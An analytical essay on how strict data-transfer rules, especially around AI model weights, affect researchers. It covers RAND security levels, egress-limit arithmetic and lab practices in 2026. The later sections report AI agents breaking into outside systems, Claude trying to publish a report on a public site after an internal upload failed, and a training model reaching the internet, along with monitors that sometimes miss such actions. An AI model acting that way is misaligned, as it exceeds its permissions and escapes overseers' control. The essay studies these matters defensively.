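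Data providers can treat researchers as partners without relying on their promises. According to *training analysts in the management of confidential data*, trust should rest on evidence such as qualifications, contracts or training. Green and Ritchie, writing after the Biobank sale, want several layers of protection designed around predictable human limitations. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the same case to argue that oversight must continue after researchers receive access. Together, these arguments favour technically blocking the copying of raw records while cooperating with researchers on the results they legitimately need to take out.

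### Partly automatic checking

Software could shorten the wait without removing the check. SACRO, a free tool for semi-automatic checking, examines each statistic as the researcher produces it. It can accept the result, reject it, or hide the risky parts and accept the rest. The researcher can request an exception and give a reason, which a human checker then considers. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents this as an advantage over fully automatic rules, because the researcher can choose how to fix a problem, subject to the checker's approval.

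The tool is mainly meant to replace one of the two human checkers. Suppose an environment receives 100 requests a week (all figures are invented), of which 85 are routine and take each checker 10 minutes, and 15 are difficult and take each checker an hour. Two checkers would spend just over 58 hours in total. If the tool replaced one checker on the routine requests, the total would fall by 24 per cent, to about 44 hours. The difficult requests would still take 30 hours, so researchers doing unusual work would benefit only if the checkers used the time saved to reach their files sooner.

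According to Green and colleagues, such tools were not yet in operation in October 2024. Trials have since begun, and Elizabeth Green describes early problems on the DARE UK research programme's website. SACRO didn't run properly on some older versions of statistical software, and it didn't recognise one established command that prepares data and fits a model in a single step. The team asked users to split the command in two, a small request that nevertheless moves some of the work from the checker to the researcher. The team is also surveying researchers about turnaround times and the tool. It is reasonable to expect SACRO to reduce delays, but the survey has not yet produced results.

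### The nuclear-weapons laboratories

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three main US nuclear-weapons laboratories, need a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating their backgrounds. They keep secret work on separate computers and can go to prison for mishandling it.

In March 1999, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist suspected of spying for China. Investigators then found that he had copied weapons-design codes to an unsecured network and portable tapes. Lee said he had wanted backups, which would make the copying a workaround, but prosecutors didn't believe him. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, the government dropped the rest, and no court found that he had spied.

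President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. Its report of June 1999, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, praised the research but called the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories, "a dysfunctional bureaucracy" incapable of reforming itself. The board blamed confused lines of responsibility as well as a culture of arrogance and disregard for authority. It recommended a more independent agency to run the weapons programme. Congress created one later that year, the National Nuclear Security Administration.

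The department had meanwhile halted classified computing at the three laboratories for about two weeks and restricted foreign visitors. It also introduced lie-detector tests. Scientists protested that the tests were unreliable, and in 2002 the National Research Council concluded that they weren't accurate enough to screen employees. These open protests don't show that scientists evaded the tests.

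A commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, reviewed the results. Its 2002 report, *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, warned that the department's policies could damage its science without making it secure. Like the advisory board, the commission blamed poor management, but it paid more attention to the mistrust between scientists and security staff. It recommended making responsibilities clearer and matching controls to the risk.

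Two years later, an inventory at Los Alamos suggested that two disks of classified data were missing. A laser also injured a student's eye that month, and the director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work at the laboratory. Staff resumed low-risk work within weeks, but some riskier work remained suspended into 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at about $120 million, and the National Nuclear Security Administration estimated it at up to $370 million.

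Investigators concluded in January 2005 that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes for them in the inventory without creating the disks. Officials still faulted the laboratory for poor control of classified media, with some justification, since it couldn't tell whether secrets were missing. But the case isn't evidence that scientists worked around a transfer rule.

Nanos had blamed a "cowboy" culture. Employees attacked him on an anonymous blog. In *Physics Today*, the Los Alamos physicist Brad Lee Holian disputed the claim that the laboratory's record was unusually bad. The blog shows how angry some employees were, but not how many agreed with them, because contributors chose whether to post.

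### How scientists differ from office staff

Scientists often have the expertise to challenge a security rule, as the dispute over lie detectors shows, but expertise in a subject doesn't always bring good judgement about disclosure. Green and colleagues say researchers may be hard to persuade to protect confidentiality, and are liable to make mistakes when they try. A confident scientist may also find it easier than an accounts clerk to decide that a rule doesn't apply to her.

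Academic researchers also have more professional autonomy. They usually work for a university, not the organisation that controls the data, so a data service can't promote or dismiss them. It can withdraw their access, which is a severe penalty if their project depends on the data, but it has little control over what they do with a file once they have it.

A three-day check matters less to a year-long research project than to a client waiting for a file, but researchers rarely release only one final table. If a paper goes through eight rounds of revised results, checking could add 24 days. The analyst can still see her own results in the enclave during each wait, so the pressure is mainly to share them with colleagues sooner, which is why video calls are so useful.

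People who believe their data are valuable should be more willing to protect them, but they may not feel that way about every file. Weapons scientists know what a bomb design could do in the wrong hands. A health researcher may value her data just as highly and still see little harm in copying records without names.

Clearances and criminal penalties give laboratory scientists far more to lose than most office staff, which makes it riskier both to break a rule and to admit a mistake. In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives of nuclear-weapons data were missing from a vault, and took about three weeks to tell the Department of Energy. Fear of punishment may explain the delay, though a wildfire also forced the laboratory to evacuate that month. The drives turned up behind a photocopier in June, and investigators never established who had put them there.

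## What transfer rules around model weights require of researchers

Scientists at the nuclear-weapons laboratories keep secret work on separate computers, and the strictest proposals for protecting AI models would have AI researchers do the same. The best-known proposal is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from an American policy research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

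| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what changes for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, no shared accounts, quick screen locks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No extra copies, restricted interfaces, two people approve sensitive code |
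| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Hardware caps on outgoing data, no phones or laptops near the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A fully isolated network, where nobody works alone |

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard that companies must meet. It said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

Even RAND's lowest security levels involve a good deal of familiar inconvenience. RAND suggests locking screens after about 60 seconds without activity, while participants in NIST's diary study complained about a 15-minute lock. RAND's examples of a strong password policy at SL2 include mandatory changes every several months, which NIST's guidelines now prohibit.

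### From free copying to restricted interfaces

The largest change in daily work comes between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, a researcher can still copy weights to another server to work on them, as long as the copy has the same protection. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and she can't make another copy. She can't open the file directly either, because anyone who can read all of it can copy it.

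RAND describes three ways researchers could work with the weights. The first limits them to functions that the security team has checked. They can send the model an input and receive its output, or train it further for a particular purpose, but they can't run their own code on the weights. The second lets them run any code they like on a protected server that limits how much data can come out. The third puts the weights on a computer or network without outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. Researchers can use the weights freely there, but they can take out only what they remember or write on paper.

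In RAND's outline, at most 100 people would have the second kind of access, at most 50 would have the third, and only 20 could copy the weights. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows fit none of the three arrangements because they need full access to the weights. These include workflows that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. A company that adopts SL3 therefore has to replace some of its researchers' tools as well as change their permissions.

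Later proposals go further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into a standard for data centres, and holds that such standards should be optimised for productivity. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A researcher can reveal some of these in a brief conversation, which a cap on outgoing data can't prevent. Rules about what colleagues may discuss are procedural, however strict the rest of the system is.

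In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still store weights on their own hardware and laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An egress limit can protect weights because they are much larger than most of the files researchers need to take out. Their size is easy to calculate:

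size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights and stores each in 2 bytes. The weights then take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes.

RAND gives two limits that are useful for comparison. Its example of a protected server at SL3 releases at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. At SL5, at most 50 gigabytes (GB) a month may leave the isolated network. The second limit is higher because it covers a whole network, but several people must also review and approve anything that leaves. The time needed to move the weights would be:

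2 TB ÷ 400 KB per hour = 5 million hours, or about 208,000 days

2 TB ÷ 50 GB per month = 40 months, or about 1,200 days

(RAND equates 400 KB an hour with about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is nearly 900.) Copying the same weights out over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit a second, another assumed figure, would take about four and a half hours.

The following table applies the two limits to files a researcher might want. All sizes are assumptions, and the last column spreads the 50 GB evenly over 30 days.

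| File | Size | At 400 KB an hour | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chart | 200 KB | 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| A log of a training run | 50 MB | 5 days | 43 minutes |
| Saved activations | 20 GB | 2,083 days | 12 days |
| The full weights | 2 TB | 208,333 days | 1,200 days |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Saving 10,000 of them, at 2 bytes each, for each of a million words or word fragments produces the 20 GB in the table. At the SL3 rate, a researcher could export a chart within a morning but would have to analyse the activations on the server and export only the results, much as users of trusted research environments do.

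A company has to set a lower limit than the full size of the weights would suggest, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful to a thief. RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller. For this model that means 200 GB or less, and 200 GB would take four months to leave at the SL5 rate. Each such margin also reduces how much researchers can export.

RAND's examples for SL3 differ widely in how much output they allow. One keeps total output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, or 20 GB for this model. Another gives each researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts, which could add up to 600 GB a year. The 1 per cent cap, split among those 50 people, would allow each about 33 MB a month, less than the single log file in the table.

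The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that companies could introduce them without significantly restricting legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. The calculations suggest that how much a limit hinders researchers depends heavily on what they do. A limit that stops one researcher from sharing activations might never affect a colleague who exports charts.

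### Which research tasks meet the rules

The rules affect some of the most routine tasks in AI research. Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training, and may need to move them to another cluster of computers. Based on descriptions by RAND and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the table shows which parts of the controls apply automatically and which still depend on someone's choice.

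| Legitimate task | Enforced control | What still depends on choice |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a checkpoint to another cluster | Only a few people can copy weights, after several others approve | Whether the approvers examine the reason |
| Studying internal activations | A restricted interface and an egress limit | Whether she exports only what she needs |
| Debugging | Blocks on unapproved software and unreviewed code changes | How carefully the reviewer reads the change |
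| Evaluation by an outside partner | The partner reaches the model through an interface, without the weights | Whether the partner checks its own test environment |
| Exporting logs and plots | An egress limit | What the files contain and where they go afterwards |

Moving a checkpoint is the most heavily controlled of these because the file is what the rules protect. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy. This is reasonable when a company sets up a new data centre, which happens rarely, but it would be a serious obstacle for a team used to copying a checkpoint whenever another cluster has free capacity.

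Interpretability researchers often want to see what happens in the layers before a model's final one, but one of RAND's restricted interfaces returns the results from the final layer. They would need either a new interface or one of the other two arrangements. They can run their own code on the protected server, within the egress limit, or save as much as they like in the isolated room, provided they do the work there.

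The main effect on debugging is delay. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before accepting any change to the code that connects users to the weights, so that several people have time to notice a malicious one. An engineer who needs three attempts to fix a fault in that code would wait at least three days, even if each correction is one line long. Popular machine-learning software would probably also fail the security review at this level, because it relies on so many other programs.

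RAND recommends that companies enforce policies through software rather than instructions wherever they can. This reduces the number of procedural rules but doesn't eliminate them, since a second person who has to approve a request can still click "approve" without thinking, as users can with a coding tool's prompts.

### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail about its weight protections. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant to stop most attackers except the most sophisticated insiders and state hackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets access to weights. She logs in with a physical security key, states why she needs access, and has a second person authorise the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically. Company devices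 also block software that isn't on an approved list.

In the same document, Anthropic calls the egress limits preliminary and says it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Some employees were therefore exempt from some rules, or had a way round them that the company knew about, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits until moving weights out undetected became very difficult, and that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems.

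Anthropic had tightened the rules considerably by the following summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and automated programs have standing access to systems containing weights. Researchers presumably have to get a route approved before they can send data from a cluster to an outside service.

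OpenAI announced similar restrictions in August 2026 but gave less detail about the weights. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for OpenAI's more capable models, along with isolated test environments and restricted network access, but doesn't specify who may copy weights or how much data may leave. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocked internet connections unless staff had explicit approval, and kept some of its technology on offline computers.

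Much of the new isolation is meant to keep AI systems in, because they were a concern in 2026 as well as thieves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A researcher whose program can't reach the internet has the same difficulty whether the block is meant to prevent theft or contain AI systems.

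Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to follow new practices. By default, they should run hacking tests without internet access, check the isolation before every evaluation and state in each prompt what the model may touch. They agree to do this, but a hurried evaluator could skip much of the work.

Some of these statements set goals, while others describe measures the companies say they have introduced. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft of its models among its goals, but this commitment doesn't show that any particular measure exists. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but a target level doesn't specify which files a researcher can move. Anthropic says it has introduced two-person approval,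 and OpenAI says it has introduced network isolation.

Independent confirmation is more limited. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds security certifications that require audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such a certificate is evidence that the company manages security systematically, but it doesn't show where the egress limit is set, whether the limit works, or how many people are exempt from it.

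### What the rules cost in research time

In 2025, Anthropic said that its stricter reviews of code changes improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", partly because Claude helped review routine changes. The claim covers only those reviews, not waiting for access to weights or working under an egress limit.

Anthropic's later effort evidently took more time away from other work. From April 2026, the company prioritised hardening its defences over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two months on this (an assumed figure), they spent 25 engineer-years in total.

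OpenAI reported larger interruptions. On 7 August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It still had to move a significant number of research jobs to more secure systems and was prioritizing safety and alignment work.

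The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that all this had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

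Monitoring also uses computing power that the company could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it checked. At that rate, if a research team's monitored jobs need 1,000 processors, monitoring them takes about 200 more.

Not all of this delay came from transfer rules. OpenAI was rebuilding its test environments, expanding its monitoring and gathering evidence about how its models behave at the same time, and it doesn't give separate figures. Most of the delay came from a one-off migration. One researcher may lose three weeks to the migration and then work almost as fast as before, while another may lose no time in August but half an hour on every later request. Neither company has said how long staff wait for a second person's approval, how many requests it refuses, or how often researchers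 abandon an experiment because the data can't leave.

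## How AI researchers are likely to respond to strict transfer rules

No AI laboratory has published how often its researchers work around transfer rules, and no independent survey or audit seems to have measured it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists, who ranked what the field should work on, such as a tamper-proof enclave for weights, but it doesn't cover what researchers do when a rule delays their work. Any prediction about them is therefore an inference from other workplaces, supplemented by a few accounts from inside the laboratories.

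### Accounts from inside the laboratories

In 2025, OpenAI limited what each team could see of other teams' work. SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, said this had made collaboration harder and slowed development. One person complained that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that people were gradually getting access to the specific things they needed.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that employees get annoyed even at fairly standard measures, such as having to use a company phone. He thinks a company couldn't accept rules that halved the speed of its research or irritated researchers so much that they all joined a competitor. This is one insider's impression, but AI researchers who are fed up with the rules can probably find another job more easily than most office workers can.

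*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters article in The Indian Express, describes the behavior closest to a workaround. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools for their work, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models, and that the company didn't always check these changes for security problems. The article doesn't say that the changes broke a rule, and OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

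In the same article, five people say employees had complained for years that OpenAI's security was too lax. Their accounts show that some AI researchers want stricter rules, though people who talk to reporters about weak security aren't a fair sample of the staff.

### Where the pressure is likely to build

If researchers respond as office staff do, most of the strain will come from small files they export constantly, such as logs, plots and checkpoints of small test models. In the compliance budget account, the effort of complying adds up with every repetition, and researchers who see no danger in exporting a chart see no benefit in waiting for permission. Copying the full weights of a leading model requires more approvals, but few researchers need to do it, and those who do can see why the rule exists.

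Suppose a team of eight exports 60 files a week from an enclave (all figures are invented). Under a uniform rule, each request takes a researcher 10 minutes to prepare and waits four hours for approval. Under graded rules, software checks plots and short logs immediately, and the researcher spends a minute on each. A checkpoint of a test model takes four minutes to request and waits an hour. Files of activations still take 10 minutes and wait four hours, while a checkpoint of the company's main model takes 30 minutes and waits a day.

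| Transfer | Number per week | Effort, uniform rule | Waiting, uniform rule | Effort, graded rules | Waiting, graded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots and short logs | 40 | 400 min | 160 h | 40 min | 0 h |
| Checkpoints of test models | 15 | 150 min | 60 h | 60 min | 15 h |
| Files of activations | 4 | 40 min | 16 h | 40 min | 16 h |
| Checkpoint of the main model | 1 | 10 min | 4 h | 30 min | 24 h |
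| Total | 60 | 600 min | 240 h | 170 min | 55 h |

Under the uniform rule, plots and short logs cause two-thirds of the effort and the waiting. The main model's checkpoint, which a thief would want most, causes less than 2 per cent. Graded rules cut the team's effort by 72 per cent and its waiting by 77 per cent, even though they make the main model's checkpoint six times as slow. (The waiting isn't all lost time, since researchers can do other work and several requests can wait at once.)

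Grading also changes how approvers spend their time. If they spend five minutes on every request under the uniform rule, they need five hours a week. Under graded rules, they might spend two minutes on each test checkpoint, 15 on each file of activations and an hour on the main model. The 20 requests would then take two and a half hours, and the most dangerous one would get 12 times as much time as before.

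Grading is weak because somebody has to decide which files are harmless, and researchers have a reason to think theirs are. Most of the interviewees at the multinational didn't consider their own information sensitive. A laboratory would therefore do better to classify files by their origin and contents than by the researcher's description, and to count even those classed as harmless towards the egress limit.

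Researchers will probably also request more standing exemptions and broad access, because someone who expects to wait every time will want to ask only once. Employees of the multinational shared accounts because approval was slow. Physical security keys make sharing accounts harder at an AI laboratory, so more researchers will probably make formal requests to the security team instead.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, have shown a similar preference for giving one broad permission over making repeated decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had set up a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to cover practically any command. A quarter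 of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. The tool offers these settings, so using them isn't necessarily a workaround, and some of the growth may come from people discovering that they exist.

Researchers may also move work to models or clusters with weaker protection. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work and any work involving Astra or its cyber models. A researcher whose experiment would run almost as well on an older model now has a reason to use that one. This would break no rule, and the company may even welcome it, since fewer people would handle its most sensitive model. But the research would suffer if results from the older model didn't hold for the newer one, especially if the aim was to find out whether the newer one is safe.

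Moving to less protected hardware is more worrying. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had investigated AI companies, heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. This was before the current controls, and the report doesn't say that strict rules elsewhere were the reason.

### Busy approvers and impatient managers

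Approvers who receive a stream of harmless requests will probably stop reading them carefully. The best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Each session included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

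Both fatigue and habituation would produce such a decline, and Anthropic doesn't report a test after a break, which might separate them. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Even early on, five out of six approved the command, so tiredness can't be the main reason for the approvals. The testers had no project of their own at stake, whereas someone approving transfers of a laboratory's weights would presumably take more care. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic reviewer it had built.

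The same users who approve 97 per cent of permission prompts reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents to them. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently pay attention to some requests. An approver might also pay attention if there were fewer requests and each required a real decision.

Judging by the multinational, managers should be most willing to tolerate shortcuts just before a deadline, when their own superiors are pressing for results. A New York Times article of September 2026, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes similar pressure higher up. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible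 so that the models could be released on time. According to The Indian Express, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, later wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

The dispute over the tests was about monitoring models, so it doesn't show that any manager let a researcher break a transfer rule. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and had slowed some of its AI development. Still, a team leader who knows executives want a release on time has little reason to delay it over a log file.

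### AI agents and the approval queue

Researchers increasingly leave parts of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent can save the researcher effort by filling in transfer requests, but it can also run more experiments and so produce more requests.

Suppose agents triple the team's transfers to 180 a week and reduce the researchers' effort to one minute each. Under the uniform rule, the researchers spend three hours a week on requests instead of ten, but the approvers' work rises from five hours to 15. If the approvers still have only five hours, they can give each request 100 seconds. Graded rules would reduce their work to seven and a half hours, still more than before the agents arrived. Under the compliance budget theory, we would then expect fewer workarounds by researchers, but the risk of careless approval would grow.

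Laboratories can have software do some of this reviewing. At OpenAI, AI systems already sort almost all initial security alerts, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the tester study and did equally well late in a session.

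The reviewer did less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer let 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about four a day for an agent that takes 1,000 such actions daily. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would surely include the systems that hold model weights.

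Human fatigue doesn't explain the agents' own unauthorised actions. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer stopped it. This resembles an employee turning to private email when the approved route fails. But Anthropic attributes such behaviour to overeagerness, meaning the agent takes more initiative than the user intended. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that when the company's models broke into outside systems, it blamed poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

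A reliable internal drive would help both the employee and the agent, because neither would need another way to transfer files. Fewer security prompts may also help a person stay attentive, but an agent that exceeds its permissions needs different training, stronger isolation or a block on the action.

A researcher may take the shortcut of giving an agent broad standing access so that she doesn't have to approve each step. The agent can then do more damage if it misjudges what she wants. Its access may also grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory where a model's access to internal resources can expand the longer the laboratory uses the model. While Anthropic's automatic mode is on, it limits this danger by suspending the user's broadest permission rules.

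### Why researchers may not behave like office staff

Many of the rules around model weights are enforced controls, which hold however impatient people become. When OpenAI stopped training runs that didn't meet its new requirements, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that "people are unable to proceed with their workloads" during the improvements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Researchers in this position may complain, change projects or leave, so a laboratory could have hardly any workarounds and still be seriously harmed by its rules.

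Researchers may also care more about what they are protecting. Staff who worry that a foreign government will steal their employer's technology have a reason to follow the rules. Those who own shares in the company have a financial reason, though it is probably weaker than it looks. Suppose 50 researchers handle the weights, and their combined compliance lowers the annual chance of theft by half a percentage point. Each researcher's compliance then lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If a theft would take $2 million off the value of a researcher's shares, her own compliance saves her an expected $200 a year. That might pay for an hour or two of her time, while the uniform rule in the example above takes an hour and a quarter every week. She would therefore need to comply out of concern for the company or the public, as many people do.

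Close monitoring should discourage workarounds, because employees seem to respond to the chance of getting caught. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises who has access to which parts of the model infrastructure and how each person uses it. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI aims to catch misbehaving models, but the system presumably also records much of what researchers do through them.

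Monitoring can be fast as well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Fortune (2026) describes a further safeguard that automatically pauses the activity if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. This default is sensible, but it puts responders under time pressure, because an alert they can't resolve stops a colleague's work.

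Laboratories can also fit their rules to the work researchers do. Brundage points out that almost no uses of AI models, even by the companies' own researchers, require direct access to the weights. He proposes adjusting the balance between security and convenience to the sensitivity of each model. If companies can do this, the strictest rules will interrupt few people, though researchers who study a model's internal workings may be among them.

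Deadlines matter less when executives put security first. The teams that Anthropic reassigned to security in 2026 had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Security was their primary task for those months, and a manager who tolerated a shortcut would only have delayed the team's return. Managers may not stay as strict once ordinary deadlines return.

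### How a harmless shortcut can help a thief

Any access that a researcher gains for convenience is also available to whoever takes over her account. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the repository that held most of the company's code. Employees had long worried that anyone with access to that repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that the repository doesn't contain model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. Nothing suggests that this broad access began as a workaround, but a standing exemption can expose a company in the same way, because an intruder could use all the access it grants even if the researcher who asked for it only needs it for one harmless file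 a week.

Harmless workarounds also make theft harder to detect. Suppose a laboratory's monitoring flags 201 unusual transfers a month, 200 by impatient researchers and one by a thief. If the security team can investigate 20, chosen at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of examining the thief's transfer. If a faster approved route reduces the harmless flagged transfers to 30, the chance rises to 65 per cent with the same number of investigations.

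The team could do better than choosing at random by starting with the largest or strangest transfers. But a thief whose transfers look like everyone else's will still be hard to pick out, and can plausibly tell an investigator that "everybody does it." Fixing an annoying rule can therefore help catch thieves as well as save researchers some trouble.

### Observations that would test the predictions

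Laboratories could check most of these predictions with records they probably already keep.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure gathers on small, frequent transfers | Most complaints and abandoned requests concern logs, plots and test checkpoints | Most concern full copies of the weights |
| Requests for standing exemptions and broad access grow | They rise faster than the number of researchers and projects, and mostly cite waiting | They stay level while waits remain long |
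| Work moves to less protected models or clusters | More experiments move there after the rules tighten, and researchers say they would have preferred the protected model | The share doesn't change, or experiments move only when the other model suits them better |
| Busy approvers stop reading | They miss more harmless test requests as the queue grows | They catch as many on busy days as on quiet ones |
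| Managers tolerate shortcuts before deadlines | Violations and after-the-fact approvals rise before a release and fall afterwards | They don't rise before a release, even with the same monitoring |

Anthropic and OpenAI both added monitoring and isolation and had projects interrupted within a few months in 2026, so a simple comparison with 2025 would show little about the effects of transfer rules. Better monitoring can also make violations seem more common because the company notices more of them.

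Introducing a new rule team by team, in random order, would avoid much of this problem. The laboratory could then publish the percentage change in refused, abandoned and exempted requests without revealing how its controls work.
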